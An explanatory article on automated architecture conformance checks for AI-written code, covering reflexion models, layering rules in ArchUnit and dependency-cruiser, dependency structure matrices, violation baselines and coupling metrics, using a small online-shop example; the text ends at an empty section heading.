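# Automated architecture conformance checks as a substitute for reading the design of AI-written code

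## What does it mean to check a design without reading the code?

Software architecture is the large-scale structure of a program: its parts, what each part is responsible for, and which parts may use which others. An architecture conformance check is a separate program that compares the code with the team's intended structure and reports the differences. The idea is much older than AI coding tools. In *Foundations for the Study of Software Architecture*, Perry and Wolf (1992) already wanted written architectures precise enough for people to analyse their dependencies and consistency. AI systems now write code faster than people can read it, and some teams have come to rely on conformance checks to keep a system consistent with its design when nobody has read the code.

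### Modules, dependencies and a forbidden import

A module is a named unit of code, usually a file or folder, that other code can use. To use one, a programmer writes an import, a line near the top of a file that names the module and makes its contents available. The importing module then has a dependency on the imported module, which means it cannot work without that module and may break when that module changes. A system's dependency graph shows every module as a point, with an arrow to each module it depends on.

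Perry and Wolf defined an architecture as elements, form and rationale. The elements process data, hold data or connect other elements. Form is the set of constraints on the elements' properties and relationships. Rationale is the reasoning behind those constraints, which mostly comes from what the system has to do for its users. In *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, a study of the instruction files that developers write for AI coding tools, Ghimire and Damian (2026) treat architecture more narrowly, as the division of a system into parts and the rules for which parts may depend on which. This definition omits rationale and covers roughly what a program can test.

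In *Understanding software architecture erosion*, a review of 73 studies, Li, Liang and colleagues (2021) distinguish the intended architecture, which is the structure a team wants, from the implemented architecture, which is the structure its code has. They add that the intended architecture is whatever the team wants now, which may no longer match the original design documents.

A small online shop shows how the two come apart. Suppose its code sits in three folders: `screens` holds the web pages, `orders` holds the business rules, and `database` holds the code that stores and fetches records. The team wants every page to get its data through `orders` and never straight from `database`. Then someone needs the account page to show the date of a customer's last order, and the quickest solution starts with this line in the page's file:

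```
import { runQuery } from "../database"
```

The code compiles. The date on the page is correct, so the code also passes the functional tests, which run the program and compare its output with the expected output. But the account page now depends on how the database arranges its tables. If the team later adds a rule to `orders` that hides cancelled orders, the account page will still show them, and if the team changes its database, the page will break. Tests of current behaviour cannot catch this dependency, but a conformance check can detect it from the import line alone.

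Let *D* be the set of arrows in the code's graph and *F* the set of arrows the team forbids. The violations are the arrows in both sets, *D* ∩ *F*. In the shop, the arrow from `screens` to `database` is a violation. Real projects have rules of this form. Ghimire and Damian give the example "the GUI must not import cmk/base", where the GUI is the part of the program that users see.

### How a design erodes

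One stray import does little damage, but as they accumulate, the implemented architecture diverges from the intended one. This gap is called architecture erosion. Perry and Wolf, who introduced the term, used it only for violations of the architecture, which they compared to knocking out load-bearing walls. They used "drift" for code added without a sense of the architecture. They thought drift rarely causes a disaster but makes the structure so unclear that people easily violate it. Later writers often use both terms for the same widening gap.

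Of the 73 studies that Li and colleagues reviewed, 47 named causes of architectural degradation, which the review sorts into 13 groups. The obvious cause is breaking a dependency rule or a design decision. Many studies also cite ill-judged changes during maintenance, deadline pressure, and new requirements that conflict with the original design. Others cite lost knowledge, either because nobody wrote the design down or because the people who knew it left. *Architectural Degradation* (Ahmad, Su and colleagues, 2025), a later review of 108 studies, reports similar causes and groups them as debts, meaning shortcuts that create problems later. It classes poor documentation as architectural debt, hasty fixes as code debt, and lost knowledge as process debt. Both reviews collect the causes that researchers have named but don't measure how much harm each one does, so a cause that many studies mention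 need not be the most damaging.

Erosion is also hard to notice from outside. Li and colleagues describe an incubation period in which a system can perform well for its users even though its structure is badly eroded. The problems appear later, when a simple change forces a string of other changes or breaks something in a distant part of the program. Small systems also erode, some of them quickly.

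### Coding agents and the volume of their code

A coding agent is an AI system that takes on a whole programming task. In *Agentic Much?*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) define it as a large language model (an AI model that generates text, including code) running in a loop with access to tools. A surrounding program sends the model the task description. The model's reply may contain a request to use a tool, such as opening a file, editing it or running the tests. The program carries out the request, adds the result to the session record and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model's reply marks the task as finished. Many agents then open a pull request, a proposed change that others can review before it joins the shared code.

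Much of the feedback in this loop comes from the compiler and the tests, and the shop's forbidden import passes both. Unless the agent's tools include a conformance check, nothing in the loop may flag the import. Human newcomers learn a system over weeks by reading code and talking to colleagues, as Ghimire and Damian point out, whereas an agent starts every session without memory of the project. It has only the code it opens and any instructions the team has left for it.

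The software consultancy Thoughtworks, in *Architecture drift reduction with LLMs* (2026), argues that this can speed up erosion, because both agents and people copy the patterns they find in the code, including the bad ones. This judgement comes from practice, and research so far has not settled the question. Ghimire and Damian cite one study in which agents' code lost its structure faster than human code over long tasks, and another that found no change in the number of structural flaws after Java projects adopted agents.

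More than 40% of pull requests on GitHub, the largest site for storing and sharing code, began as an agent's draft in September 2026, up from 17% in March, according to *Octoverse* (2026), the company's annual report. EconoTimes, in *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), puts the number of these pull requests at 110 million that month, about six times as many as in March. Commits, the saved sets of changes that make up a pull request, reached about 7.4 billion in September. That is more than five times the figure a year earlier according to EconoTimes, and six times according to Tom's Hardware, in *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code* (2026). Over the full year, developers sent code to the site 17.9 billion times, which Constantin (2026), in *GitHub Universe*, notes is more than in 2024 and 2025 combined.

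These figures count activity, and a commit may be a tiny change. Counting projects gives a steadier measure. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) put the share of GitHub projects with visible traces of an agent at 15 to 19% in October 2025. Robbes and colleagues found 22 to 29% in February 2026, in a sample of 128,018 projects, and also found that commits made with an agent's help were larger than those people wrote alone. Their follow-up, *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026), looked at nearly 12,800 projects created after August 2025. By April 2026, 72 to 76% of these showed traces, compared with 26 to 33% of the older projects. Among the new projects with traces, 41% had them in more than a fifth of their commits. The true shares may well be higher, since developers can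 switch the traces off.

Nobody has measured how much of the world's new code comes from AI, but individual companies publish their own figures. Google said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of its new code, up from 50% the previous autumn, and that engineers approved the result (EconoTimes, *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*, 2026).

Better evidence that people cannot keep up with the reading comes from inside firms. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed 718 companies from January 2021 to March 2026 and compared those that adopted AI tools early with those that adopted them late or not at all. Coding agents raised the number of lines of code by 30% and the number of pull requests by 23%, but the rise in completed tasks was too small to distinguish from zero, and the estimates rule out a gain above 12%. Chen and Stratton trace the shortfall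 to code review, where a colleague reads a change before it goes in. Reviewers took longer, left more comments and sent more changes back for revision. The data end before the jump in agent activity that GitHub recorded over the summer, so a fairly modest increase in code was enough to make reading the bottleneck.

Reading code for its design is even slower than reading it for mistakes. Perry and Wolf likened source code to a building with no skin, such as the Pompidou Centre in Paris, which has its pipes and ducts on the outside. Every detail is visible, which makes the plan of the building very hard to make out. A reviewer who reads one pull request at a time sees only a few of those details. Some teams have stopped trying to keep up by reading the code themselves, including one at OpenAI whose codebase has no hand-written code.

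### Four families of tools

Teams in this position can use several kinds of automatic checks. The broadest category is the fitness function, which is any automatic test of an architectural property, whether a pass-or-fail rule ("no page imports the database") or a measured threshold ("no module depends on more than twenty others"). Dependency-rule checkers are a common kind of fitness function. They extract the dependencies from the code and compare them with a list of what the team permits or forbids. ArchUnit, which Thoughtworks recommends in combination with language models, is a well-known dependency-rule checker for Java. A linter is a program that scans source code for breaches of a convention. A layering linter checks the order of a system's parts, say `screens` above `orders` above `database`, and reports any import that runs in the wrong direction, or that skips a layer if the team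 forbids that.

Architecture recovery tools group a codebase's modules into larger parts, so that a person can look at a map of a few dozen boxes instead of thousands of files. They work from the existing code and need no statement of the intended design.

A team can run a checker or linter on every proposed change and reject any that adds a violation. But Ahmad and colleagues found that most tools in the literature detect degradation after it has happened and seldom help to prevent or repair it.

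### What a reader of the design finds out

A checker does only part of what a person does when they read code to learn how a system is built and whether its structure is sound. That person can answer three questions.

Conformance checks test whether the code follows the design. They do this more thoroughly and consistently than a person, because a checker examines every file on every change and applies every rule equally strictly. But it can only apply rules that someone has written down, and someone has to notice when a rule goes out of date as the intended architecture changes. A violation may mean either that the code is wrong or that the team has changed its mind and left the old rule in place.

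A conformance checker cannot tell whether a design is good. In the shop, it can establish that no page accesses the database directly. It cannot judge whether a shop of that size needs three layers, or whether `orders` has also taken on invoicing, stock control and customer emails, because the import rule holds either way. Those judgments require the rationale, which Perry and Wolf include in their definition of architecture but dependency rules leave out. A reader who knows why the team separated pages from data can judge whether the separation is still worthwhile, and human reviewers do ask for changes that no written rule requires.

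A program that inspects code cannot tell whether anyone understands the system. Ghimire and Damian cite the computer scientist Peter Naur, who argued that much of the knowledge of a program exists only in its developers' heads. Developers used to pick up that knowledge while writing code and reading each other's. If an agent writes the account page and a checker approves its imports, the page may have no faults, yet nobody on the team may know how it works. Losing this knowledge can also weaken the checks, because the people who write and update the rules need to understand the design. Li and colleagues list such loss among the causes of erosion.

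## How does a checker compare code with an intended design?

A conformance checker extracts the dependencies from the code, assigns each file to a component of the intended architecture, reads which relations the team permits between components, compares the actual dependencies with the permitted ones, and reports the differences. People have to supply the permitted relations and the mapping of files to components. The rest is automatic, and the comparison is little more than set arithmetic.

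A larger version of the online shop shows each step. It has seven modules in four folders. The `web` folder holds the pages, `service` the business rules, `storage` the code that saves and fetches records, and `audit` a module for logging changes. The code contains eight imports:

```
web/orders       ->  service/orders
web/admin        ->  service/billing
web/admin        ->  storage/orders
service/orders   ->  storage/orders
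service/billing  ->  storage/billing
service/orders   ->  service/billing
service/billing  ->  service/orders
storage/billing  ->  service/billing
```

The seventh module, `audit/log`, does not appear in the list. The team expects the business rules to record changes there, but no module imports it.

### Extracting the dependencies

Checkers differ in what they read. ArchUnit reads bytecode, the compiled form of a Java program. Java code consists of classes, which bundle data with the operations on it, and packages, which are folders of classes. ArchUnit records each time a class calls another class's operations, uses its data or creates one of its objects. It also records looser links, such as when a class names another as the type of a parameter.

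Other tools use less detail from the code. *Architectural Consistency Checking in Plugin-Based Software Systems* (Greifenberg, Müller and Rumpe, 2015) describes a checker for a company whose applications shared roughly 800 plugins. It reads only the manifest files, in which each plugin lists the other plugins it requires. ark-cli, a small recent checker, matches whole projects to layers, and it scans the import lines in C# files only if the team configures it to.

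A coarse graph is easy to extract but omits everything inside its units, so the plugin checker cannot detect a bad dependency between two classes of the same plugin. A finer graph also lets a team distinguish kinds of dependency. Terra and Valente (2009), in *A dependency constraint language to manage object-oriented software architectures*, store a type with each dependency, such as calling a class, creating an object of it or extending it. All these tools use static analysis, which inspects the program without running it, so they miss some dependencies that arise only when it runs.

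### Assigning files to components

A graph of thousands of files is too detailed to compare with a design of five or ten boxes. In *Software Reflexion Models*, Murphy, Notkin and Sullivan (1995) solved this with a map, a list of patterns that assigns files to boxes. They tried it with a developer who knew how Unix systems usually manage memory but had never worked on NetBSD, a Unix system of about 250,000 lines in 1,900 files. The developer's map needed only seven lines, one of which assigned every function in a file with "pager" in its name to a box called Pager. Files that matched no line stayed out of the comparison, which suited the developer, who cared about only one part of the system.

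The shop's map needs four lines, one per folder. Many current tools include the map in the rules. In ArchUnit, for instance, the pattern `..service..` covers any package with `service` somewhere in its path.

Name patterns are convenient but can fail silently. Terra and Valente warn that a component may miss new or renamed classes unless developers follow the naming conventions. If someone puts a new page in a folder named `pages`, no rule about `web` applies to it, and the check passes. By default, an ArchUnit rule fails if its pattern no longer matches any class, for example after a team renames a package. But if the pattern still matches nine of the ten classes it should cover, ArchUnit doesn't report the missing one. ark-cli instead warns about projects that belong to no layer, and its strict mode turns the warning into a failure.

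### Convergence, divergence and absence

With the map in place, the comparison is short. Let *H* be the set of arrows between components in the team's drawing. Let *M* be the set of arrows between components in the code, so that *M* contains an arrow from *A* to *B* whenever some module in *A* depends on some module in *B*. Murphy and colleagues sort the arrows into three groups:

- Convergences, *H* ∩ *M*: the arrow is in both the drawing and the code.
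- Divergences, *M* \ *H*: the arrow is in the code but not in the drawing.
- Absences, *H* \ *M*: the arrow is in the drawing but not in the code.

The result is called a reflexion model. Suppose the shop's team draws three arrows, from `web` to `service`, from `service` to `storage` and from `service` to `audit`. The first two are convergences because the code also contains them, with two imports behind each. The third is an absence because no import matches it. The code also has two arrows the team didn't draw, from `web` to `storage` and from `storage` to `service`, with one import behind each. These are divergences. This count leaves out imports within a component. By the formula alone, the two imports between `service/orders` and `service/billing` would form a third divergence, an arrow from `service` to itself.

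For NetBSD, the developer had drawn an arrow from Pager to FileSystem. The tool reported that arrow as an absence and calls in the opposite direction as a divergence. After looking at those calls, the developer concluded that the file system contained optimisations that relied on information from the pager, so the mistake was in the drawing rather than the code. Anyone changing either part needs to know about this link, and the developer found it and several others in a one-hour session.

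An engineer at Microsoft used the method on a much larger scale, to prepare a reorganisation of Excel. The tool extracted almost 120,000 calls and references to shared data from over a million lines of code. The map grew to nearly 1,000 entries, and the engineer recomputed the model several times a day for four weeks. The map can therefore take very little work or a lot, depending on how well the folders already match the design and how much detail the task requires.

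Murphy and colleagues also report smaller cases. A 6,000-line subsystem matched its design documents completely, while a compiler that students had found hard to change showed divergences between almost every pair of components. These are the inventors' own case reports and have no comparison group, but they show that the method can distinguish a well-structured system from a poorly structured one.

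The comparison was originally meant to help engineers understand a system, and the paper states that the approach is not meant to enforce a structure. An engineer who found a divergence could correct the drawing. Later tools turned the same comparison into a conformance check. Gleirscher, Golubitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *On the Benefit of Automated Static Analysis for Small and Medium-Sized Software Enterprises*, ran such a check with ConQAT at five small and medium-sized companies. They built each model from what the company told them about its architecture, ran the analysis and then discussed every violation with the company to exclude those it tolerated and to find out whether the model was right. Introducing ConQAT and the study's other analysis tools mostly took less than an hour of work. Listing the divergences therefore took little work, but people who knew the system had to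 decide which of them were defects.

Absences need even more interpretation, because an arrow in a drawing can have two meanings. If it means "`service` may use `audit`", an absence is harmless. If it means "`service` does use `audit`", an absence means the shop is failing to log its changes. An absence can also come from a gap in the map, such as a logging module that no pattern covers. Murphy and colleagues' tool therefore lets the engineer list the code that the model left out.

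### Strict and relaxed layering

Many teams write layering rules instead of drawing the design. In this example, `web` is above `service`, which is above `storage`. Strict layering allows a module to import only from its own layer or the next one down, while relaxed layering also allows imports from any lower layer.

Under strict layering, the shop has two violations. The import from `web/admin` to `storage/orders` skips a layer, and the import from `storage/billing` to `service/billing` points upward. Relaxed layering permits the skip, so only the upward import is a violation. A team has to choose between strict and relaxed layering based on information that is not in the code, such as how often it expects to change its database.

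If the shop were written in Java, its strict rule in ArchUnit could look like this:

```
layeredArchitecture()
    .consideringAllDependencies()
    .layer("Web").definedBy("..web..")
    .layer("Service").definedBy("..service..")
    .layer("Storage").definedBy("..storage..")
    .whereLayer("Web").mayNotBeAccessedByAnyLayer()
    .whereLayer("Service").mayOnlyBeAccessedByLayers("Web")
    .whereLayer("Storage").mayOnlyBeAccessedByLayers("Service")
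```

The three lines that begin with `.layer` define the map, and the three that begin with `.whereLayer` define the permitted relations. Adding "Web" to the list in the last line makes the rule relaxed.

For JavaScript, a team might use dependency-cruiser, which takes rules as pairs of path patterns:

```
{
  "forbidden": [
    {
      "name": "web-not-to-storage",
      "comment": "pages get stored data through service",
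      "severity": "error",
      "from": { "path": "^web/" },
      "to": { "path": "^storage/" }
    }
  ]
}
```

The caret marks the start of the path, so the rule covers every file in the `web` folder and catches the import from `web/admin` to `storage/orders`. Strict layering also requires two more rules, which prohibit imports from `service` to `web` and from `storage` to either layer above it. Those two rules alone would enforce only relaxed layering.

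The two snippets differ in how they treat code that neither one mentions. Suppose someone adds a folder named `reports` whose code reads directly from `storage`. The ArchUnit rule allows only one layer to use `storage`, so it catches the new import. The dependency-cruiser rule forbids one specific pair, which doesn't include `reports`, so it misses the import.

Rule languages handle this problem through their defaults. The language of Greifenberg and colleagues allows every dependency that no rule mentions, although a team can change this setting. ark-cli forbids everything that the team has not listed. Sangal, Jordan and colleagues (2005), in *Using Dependency Models to Manage Complex Software Architecture*, leave the choice to the first line. Their tool reads rules in order, and a later rule can override an earlier one, so strict layering for the shop starts with a general ban and then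 makes exceptions:

```
$root cannot-use $root
web can-use web, service
service can-use service, storage
storage can-use storage
```

Here `$root` stands for the whole system. A general ban is safer when nobody reads the code, because somebody must decide whether to allow each new kind of dependency. It also produces more false alarms. If a developer adds a connection from `service` to `audit/log` that the team always wanted, this version reports a violation until somebody adds the permission.

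Some languages also restrict the kind of dependency. In Terra and Valente's language, a team can let many modules use a class but let only one create objects of it. More detailed rules can conflict more easily. If one rule lets only module A create objects of a class and another lets only module B create them, no code that creates those objects can satisfy both. The checker does not look for such contradictions. It reports a violation wherever the objects are created, and a person has to work out that the rules are at fault.

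### Why a list of prohibitions cannot report an absence

If a team writes down only what it forbids, the violations are *D* ∩ *F*, as in the smaller shop, where *D* is the set of dependency arrows in the code and *F* is the set of forbidden ones. Deleting an import makes *D* smaller, so it can never create a violation. If someone deleted all eight imports, the shop would stop working, but the checker would report no violations.

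To detect that `service` never uses `audit`, a checker needs a set *R* of required arrows and must compute *R* \ *D*, the required arrows that are missing from the code. Lists of prohibitions or permissions don't help, because code can leave out a dependency without violating either. ArchUnit, for example, can take a component diagram as a rule, but it treats the arrows as permissions. It reports dependencies that are missing from the diagram, but unlike a reflexion model, it doesn't report absences, which are arrows in the diagram that the code lacks.

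Some rule languages can require dependencies as well as forbid them. The *Rules reference* for dependency-cruiser describes "required" rules alongside "forbidden" and "allowed" ones, and includes an example in which certain modules must depend at least once on a framework's base controller. A similar rule could require every module in `service` to import `audit/log`.

Terra and Valente offer "must" rules too, but only for features visible in the outline of a class, such as which class it extends or which annotations (labels in the code) it carries. They left out calls because they wanted to restrict the inner workings of classes rather than prescribe them. In their language, the shop's team could require an "audited" label on every class in `service` but could not require a call to the log.

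A "must" rule is stricter than an arrow in a reflexion model because it applies to each class or module separately. Suppose the model has an arrow from `service` to `audit`, but no service module imports `audit/log`. The checker reports an absence. If `service/orders` then adds the import, the absence becomes a convergence, even though `service/billing` still lacks it. A "must" rule covering every service module would still flag `service/billing`.

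### Asking questions of the code

Code query languages do not start from a fixed set of rule types. The tool stores the modules and their relations as tables, and the team writes a database query that selects whatever it considers wrong. In simplified form, a query for pages that bypass the business rules would be:

```
select importer, imported
from imports
where importer like 'web/%' and imported like 'storage/%'
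```

Each row the query returns is a violation, and the check passes if there are none. In the shop, the query returns one row, with `web/admin` and `storage/orders`. Gleirscher and colleagues mention Semmle's .QL as an example of this kind of query language. Such a language can also follow chains of imports and find, for instance, that `web/orders` reaches `storage/billing` through two modules in `service`.

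Writing a check by hand gives more freedom but makes the check harder to read. In an example from ArchUnit's guide, a handwritten loop that collects the service classes and inspects each of their calls takes about twenty lines, and a reader has to work through them to learn what it enforces. The equivalent ArchUnit rule reads almost like an English sentence. Teams can also extend the rule language with their own conditions, such as one in the guide that lets only methods with a security label touch classes that hold sensitive data. A rule of that kind is itself a small program and can contain bugs.

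### The dependency structure matrix

All the methods so far presuppose that somebody knows the intended structure. A dependency structure matrix helps to find one. Engineers first used such matrices to plan product development, with tasks in place of modules, and Sangal and colleagues applied them to managing the dependencies of software. The matrix has one row and one column for each module. An X means that the module of the column depends on the module of the row. For the shop it looks like this:

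| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 web/orders | · | | | | | | |
| 2 web/admin | | · | | | | | |
| 3 service/orders | X | | · | X | | | |
| 4 service/billing | | X | X | · | | X | |
| 5 storage/orders | | X | X | | · | | |
| 6 storage/billing | | | | X | | · | |
| 7 audit/log | | | | | | | · |

Column 2 shows that `web/admin` depends on `service/billing` and `storage/orders`. The rows run from the highest layer to the lowest, so an import that points down the list produces a mark below the diagonal. A system without cycles can always be ordered so that no marks fall above the diagonal.

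The shop has two marks above the diagonal, and no reordering removes both. `service/orders` and `service/billing` import each other, and so do `service/billing` and `storage/billing`. Each of these three modules can reach the other two through imports, so they form one cyclic group. A partitioning algorithm finds such groups and places their members next to each other, so that every mark outside a group lies below the diagonal. In the shop, it would place `storage/billing` with the two service modules, away from `storage/orders`. In practice, the billing code in the two folders behaves like a single unit.

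Checks for cycles and checks for layers overlap only partly:

| Problem in the shop | Strict layering | Relaxed layering | Cycle check | Reflexion model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `web/admin` imports `storage/orders` | violation | passes | passes | divergence |
| `storage/billing` imports `service/billing` | violation | violation | part of the cyclic group | divergence |
| The two service modules import each other | passes | passes | part of the cyclic group | left out |
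| No module in `service` imports `audit/log` | passes | passes | passes | absence |

None of the four methods reports every problem. The result of a cycle check also depends on the size of the units it compares. ArchUnit can look for cycles between top-level folders or between all the packages inside them. At the folder level, the shop has one cycle, between `service` and `storage`. Once the team removes the upward import, the folder-level check passes, although the two service modules still import each other.

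Sangal and colleagues tried the matrix on Haystack, a research program of almost 200,000 lines for managing personal information. Its original designer had left, and there was no diagram of its architecture. The first matrix followed the program's folders and had many marks above the diagonal. A graduate student who had written extensions for Haystack, but did not know the whole codebase, used the partitioning algorithm to help regroup the modules until a mostly layered structure appeared. Four regions of the new matrix that should have been empty contained dependencies. One had dependencies from the basic data model, where developers had put helper functions simply because they were easy to find there. Another had dependencies caused by two overlapping inference engines that the team was already thinking of redesigning.

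The student then wrote rules to preserve the new structure, including one that barred the user interface from depending on the server. The study ended before anyone could tell whether the rules worked in daily development. It also found that matrices take practice to read, since following a chain of dependencies means going back and forth between rows and columns. Even so, the method is still in use. SciTools' *Enforce dependency rules ("X must not depend on Y")*, a help page for an analysis tool, recommends checking the matrix for unwanted dependencies before deciding which rules to write.

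### Reports and baselines

A useful report identifies the line at fault. When an ArchUnit rule fails, the message gives the rule's text, the number of violations and, for each violation, the two methods involved and the file and line number. The team can attach a reason to the rule, which also appears in the message. The tool runs as part of the ordinary test suite, so a violation fails the build. Terra and Valente expected most architects to prefer a nightly run, because developers sometimes break a rule for an hour while looking for a bug. Greifenberg and colleagues instead show violations in the programming environment as soon as they arise, and grade them. A team can mark a dependency as forbidden, or as tolerated while it decides whether to allow it.

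A blocking check can be hard to introduce in an old codebase that already contains many violations. Terra and Valente wrote 18 constraints for a personnel system that the Brazilian government's data-processing service used, and checked three versions of the system against them. The third version, which had more than 2,300 classes, broke 12 of the constraints and had violations in 194 classes. If a team turned on a blocking check in such a system, every build would fail until someone had fixed every violation.

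A checker can store the violations it finds on its first run as a baseline, *B*. On later runs, it reports only the current violations, *V*, that are not in the baseline (*V* \ *B*). ArchUnit also deletes an entry from the baseline once the violation is fixed, so *B* becomes *B* ∩ *V*. The baseline can therefore shrink but not grow, and a fixed violation is reported if it returns.

In the shop example, the team can adopt strict layering by recording the two existing violations, the skipped layer and the upward import, in the baseline, and the build will pass. If a coding agent later adds an import from `web/orders` to `storage/billing`, the build fails and the report lists only that import.

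ArchUnit ignores line numbers when it matches violations against its stored list, so an old violation that moves down the file still counts as old. If someone renames the method that contains it, the stored text no longer matches and the violation counts as new. A configuration setting replaces the stored list with all current violations and reports success. This is useful after a deliberate design change, but it also lets a team accept any number of new violations at once.

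dependency-cruiser uses a separate command to create its baseline and an option to skip the violations in it, according to Tessl's *CLI tools*, a guide to its commands. godep-cruiser (2026), a reimplementation for the Go language, is stricter about old entries. It fails the run if the baseline lists a violation that no longer exists. Its documentation describes this as an addition to the original, where an outdated entry could presumably go on excusing the same import if it came back.

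Suppressions are less precise than baselines. In ArchUnit, a team can list text patterns and ignore every violation whose message matches one of them. A pattern for `web/admin` would excuse its existing import from `storage/orders`, but it would also excuse the same page if it later skipped another layer. With either a suppression or a baseline, code can pass the check while still breaking the rules. Passing with a baseline means that the code has no new violations, and someone still needs to read the list of old ones.

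## Which structural properties can be turned into automatic checks?

Besides enforcing import rules, automated architecture checks can test where files are, how heavily modules depend on each other, what data a function handles and which files tend to change together. These checks need different evidence, and a pass means something different for each.

### The fitness function

In *Building Evolutionary Architectures*, Ford, Parsons and Kua (2017) called all such tests fitness functions. The term comes from genetic algorithms, which improve a design through small changes over many generations and score each result. O'Reilly's *Chapter 2. Fitness Functions*, an extract from the book, gives the example of a wing, whose score might combine wind resistance, weight and air flow. In software, a fitness function is anything that provides "an objective integrity assessment" of an architectural characteristic.

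That definition covers far more than structure. It includes speed and security tests, monitoring tools, and some human work. In the book's example, a fictional company called PenultimateWidgets has an invoicing service that cannot go live until an accountant has audited the tax code, and the book treats that audit as a fitness function. Later usage can be narrower. *Architecture Fitness Functions in .NET With ArchUnitNET*, a programmer's guide from milanjovanovic.tech, limits the term to automatic checks of structure and contrasts them with unit tests, which check behaviour.

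Ford and colleagues classify fitness functions by scope and timing. An atomic function tests one aspect of the architecture, while a holistic function tests several in combination. A triggered function runs when something happens, such as a developer submitting a change, while a continual function runs all the time. Their examples cover all four combinations:

| | Triggered | Continual |
|---|---|---|
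| Atomic | a unit test that fails if modules depend on each other in a cycle | a tool that keeps calling a company's web services to see whether they handle errors correctly |
| Holistic | a test of how tighter security affects the number of users a system can serve | Netflix's Chaos Monkey, which causes faults in the live system so that teams have to build services that survive them |

Most structural checks are atomic and triggered, meaning that each tests one aspect of the architecture and runs in response to an event. In *Building Evolutionary Architectures, 2nd Edition*, Ford, Parsons and colleagues (2022) present fitness functions as an alternative to manual code reviews and architecture review boards, which they consider inefficient.

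Some companies now run such checks on a large scale. *Scaling ArchUnit with Nebula ArchRules* (Burns and Yuan, 2026) describes a system Netflix built to share ArchUnit rules among its tens of thousands of Java repositories. By May 2026, Netflix was running 358 rules across more than 5,000 repositories, according to sysdesign-wiki's *Nebula ArchRules*.

### Names and locations

The simplest checks need only a list of files. The tool compares each path with a pattern, or each file's line count with a limit. *ContextCov* (2026), which describes a tool that turns instructions for coding agents into checks, gives an example from Microsoft's code editor, VS Code. No file may sit directly in the folder `src/vs/workbench`; it must go into a permitted subfolder, such as `browser` or `services`. Naming rules work the same way. The guide from milanjovanovic.tech has a rule that the name of every handler,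 a class that processes one kind of request, must end in "Handler".

A file can pass a check on its name and location even if its contents belong elsewhere. *ContextCov* gives the hypothetical example of an agent that writes a general function for tidying file paths and puts it in `workbench/common`, next to the code that calls it, although VS Code keeps such functions in its `base` folder. If the team allows files in `workbench/common`, a path rule will accept this one because the path doesn't show how general the function is.

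Size limits are just as crude. A developer can satisfy a 500-line limit by cutting a 900-line file in two, even if neither half makes sense without the other.

The most useful check of this kind is probably the rule that every file must lie in a known folder. Dependency rules apply only to files that the team has assigned to a component, so a page in a new `pages` folder could escape every rule about `web`. By default, eslint-plugin-boundaries, an extension to a popular JavaScript linter, also applies no rules to files whose type it does not recognise, but its `no-unknown-files` rule reports them. An agent can still pass every check by putting a file in the wrong known folder. For example, a new page in `service` would be allowed to import from `storage`.

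### The dependency graph

Checks of dependency direction and cycles need the imports as well as the file list. A tool can use the same information to check that code outside a module imports only its public interface, the part its developers intend others to use, by looking at which file each import reaches. archfit (2026), a checker for several languages, gives the example of a file in module `a` that imports `pkg/b/internal/impl.go` when the team has declared only `pkg/b/api` public. The check fails, and archfit generates a repair task for the coding agent with the goal, the files to edit and the command that will test the result.

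If the check passes, the team can reorganise the rest of `b` without editing imports elsewhere. The interface may still be poor. An agent that needs an internal function can move it into `api`, and if this happens often enough, almost everything in the module becomes public.

Rules about external libraries check imports of code from outside the project. ArchUnit includes several, such as one that bans Java's built-in logging library. In the shop, the team could let only `storage` import the database library. If that check passed, replacing the library would require new imports in just that folder, though code elsewhere might still rely on how that database behaves.

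Such rules can also describe a whole architectural style. ArchUnit has a ready-made rule for the "onion" style, which puts the business logic at the centre and connects it to outside systems through adapters. Under this rule, the centre cannot depend on any adapter, and adapters cannot depend on each other. InfoQ's *Agentic Fitness Functions* recommends fixed rules as the main way to enforce dependency direction, although such rules cannot always distinguish deliberate sharing from an accidental shortcut.

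### Measurements on the graph

Instead of asking whether a particular arrow exists, a tool can count the arrows. Robert Martin, a writer on software design, proposed several measures based on a component's outgoing dependencies (*Ce*, for efferent coupling) and incoming ones (*Ca*, for afferent coupling). Instability is the outgoing share of the total:

*I* = *Ce* / (*Ca* + *Ce*)

For the seven modules of the shop, the values are:

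| Module | Outgoing | Incoming | Instability |
|---|---|---|---|
| `web/orders` | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| `web/admin` | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| `service/orders` | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| `service/billing` | 2 | 3 | 0.4 |
| `storage/orders` | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| `storage/billing` | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| `audit/log` | 0 | 0 | undefined |

An instability of 0 means that other modules depend on this one and it depends on none, so changing it may affect others, but changes to other modules can't force it to change. Despite its name, instability doesn't measure how often a module changes. According to spinellis.gr's *Dependency Metrics on Packages*, Martin's Stable Dependencies Principle is that less stable packages should depend on more stable ones.

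archlinter, a linter for TypeScript, turns the principle into a rule. Its sample settings cover modules with at least five dependencies and require a difference of at least 0.3 in instability before the tool reports a violation. A pass establishes that no heavily connected module depends on a much less stable one.

An import can satisfy Martin's principle and still violate the team's layering. In the shop, the layering requires `service` to use `storage`, but `service/billing` (instability 0.4) breaks the principle by importing `storage/billing` (0.5). The reverse import would satisfy the principle, although the layering forbids it. Because the two values differ by only 0.1, archlinter's settings would not count either import as a violation.

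The ratio also hides the number of dependencies. CodeOpinion's *Write Stable Code using Coupling Metrics* points out that a project can have an instability of 1 with one dependency or with ten, and that the two cases are very different. Counts have a similar problem because they ignore what the dependencies are. By default, the code measurement tool Qualimetrix treats the use of 50 types from an external parser like the use of 50 of the application's own services, so it offers a second count that excludes external frameworks.

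Tools also differ in what they count. ArchTest, a library for the Elixir language, counts the modules on each side of a package's boundary, while spinellis.gr counts whole packages. If each of the shop's folders is a package, ArchTest's definition gives `storage` an instability of 0.25 and `service` 0.4, and the other definition gives both 0.33. So `storage` is more stable than `service` only by ArchTest's definition.

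### Who chooses the threshold?

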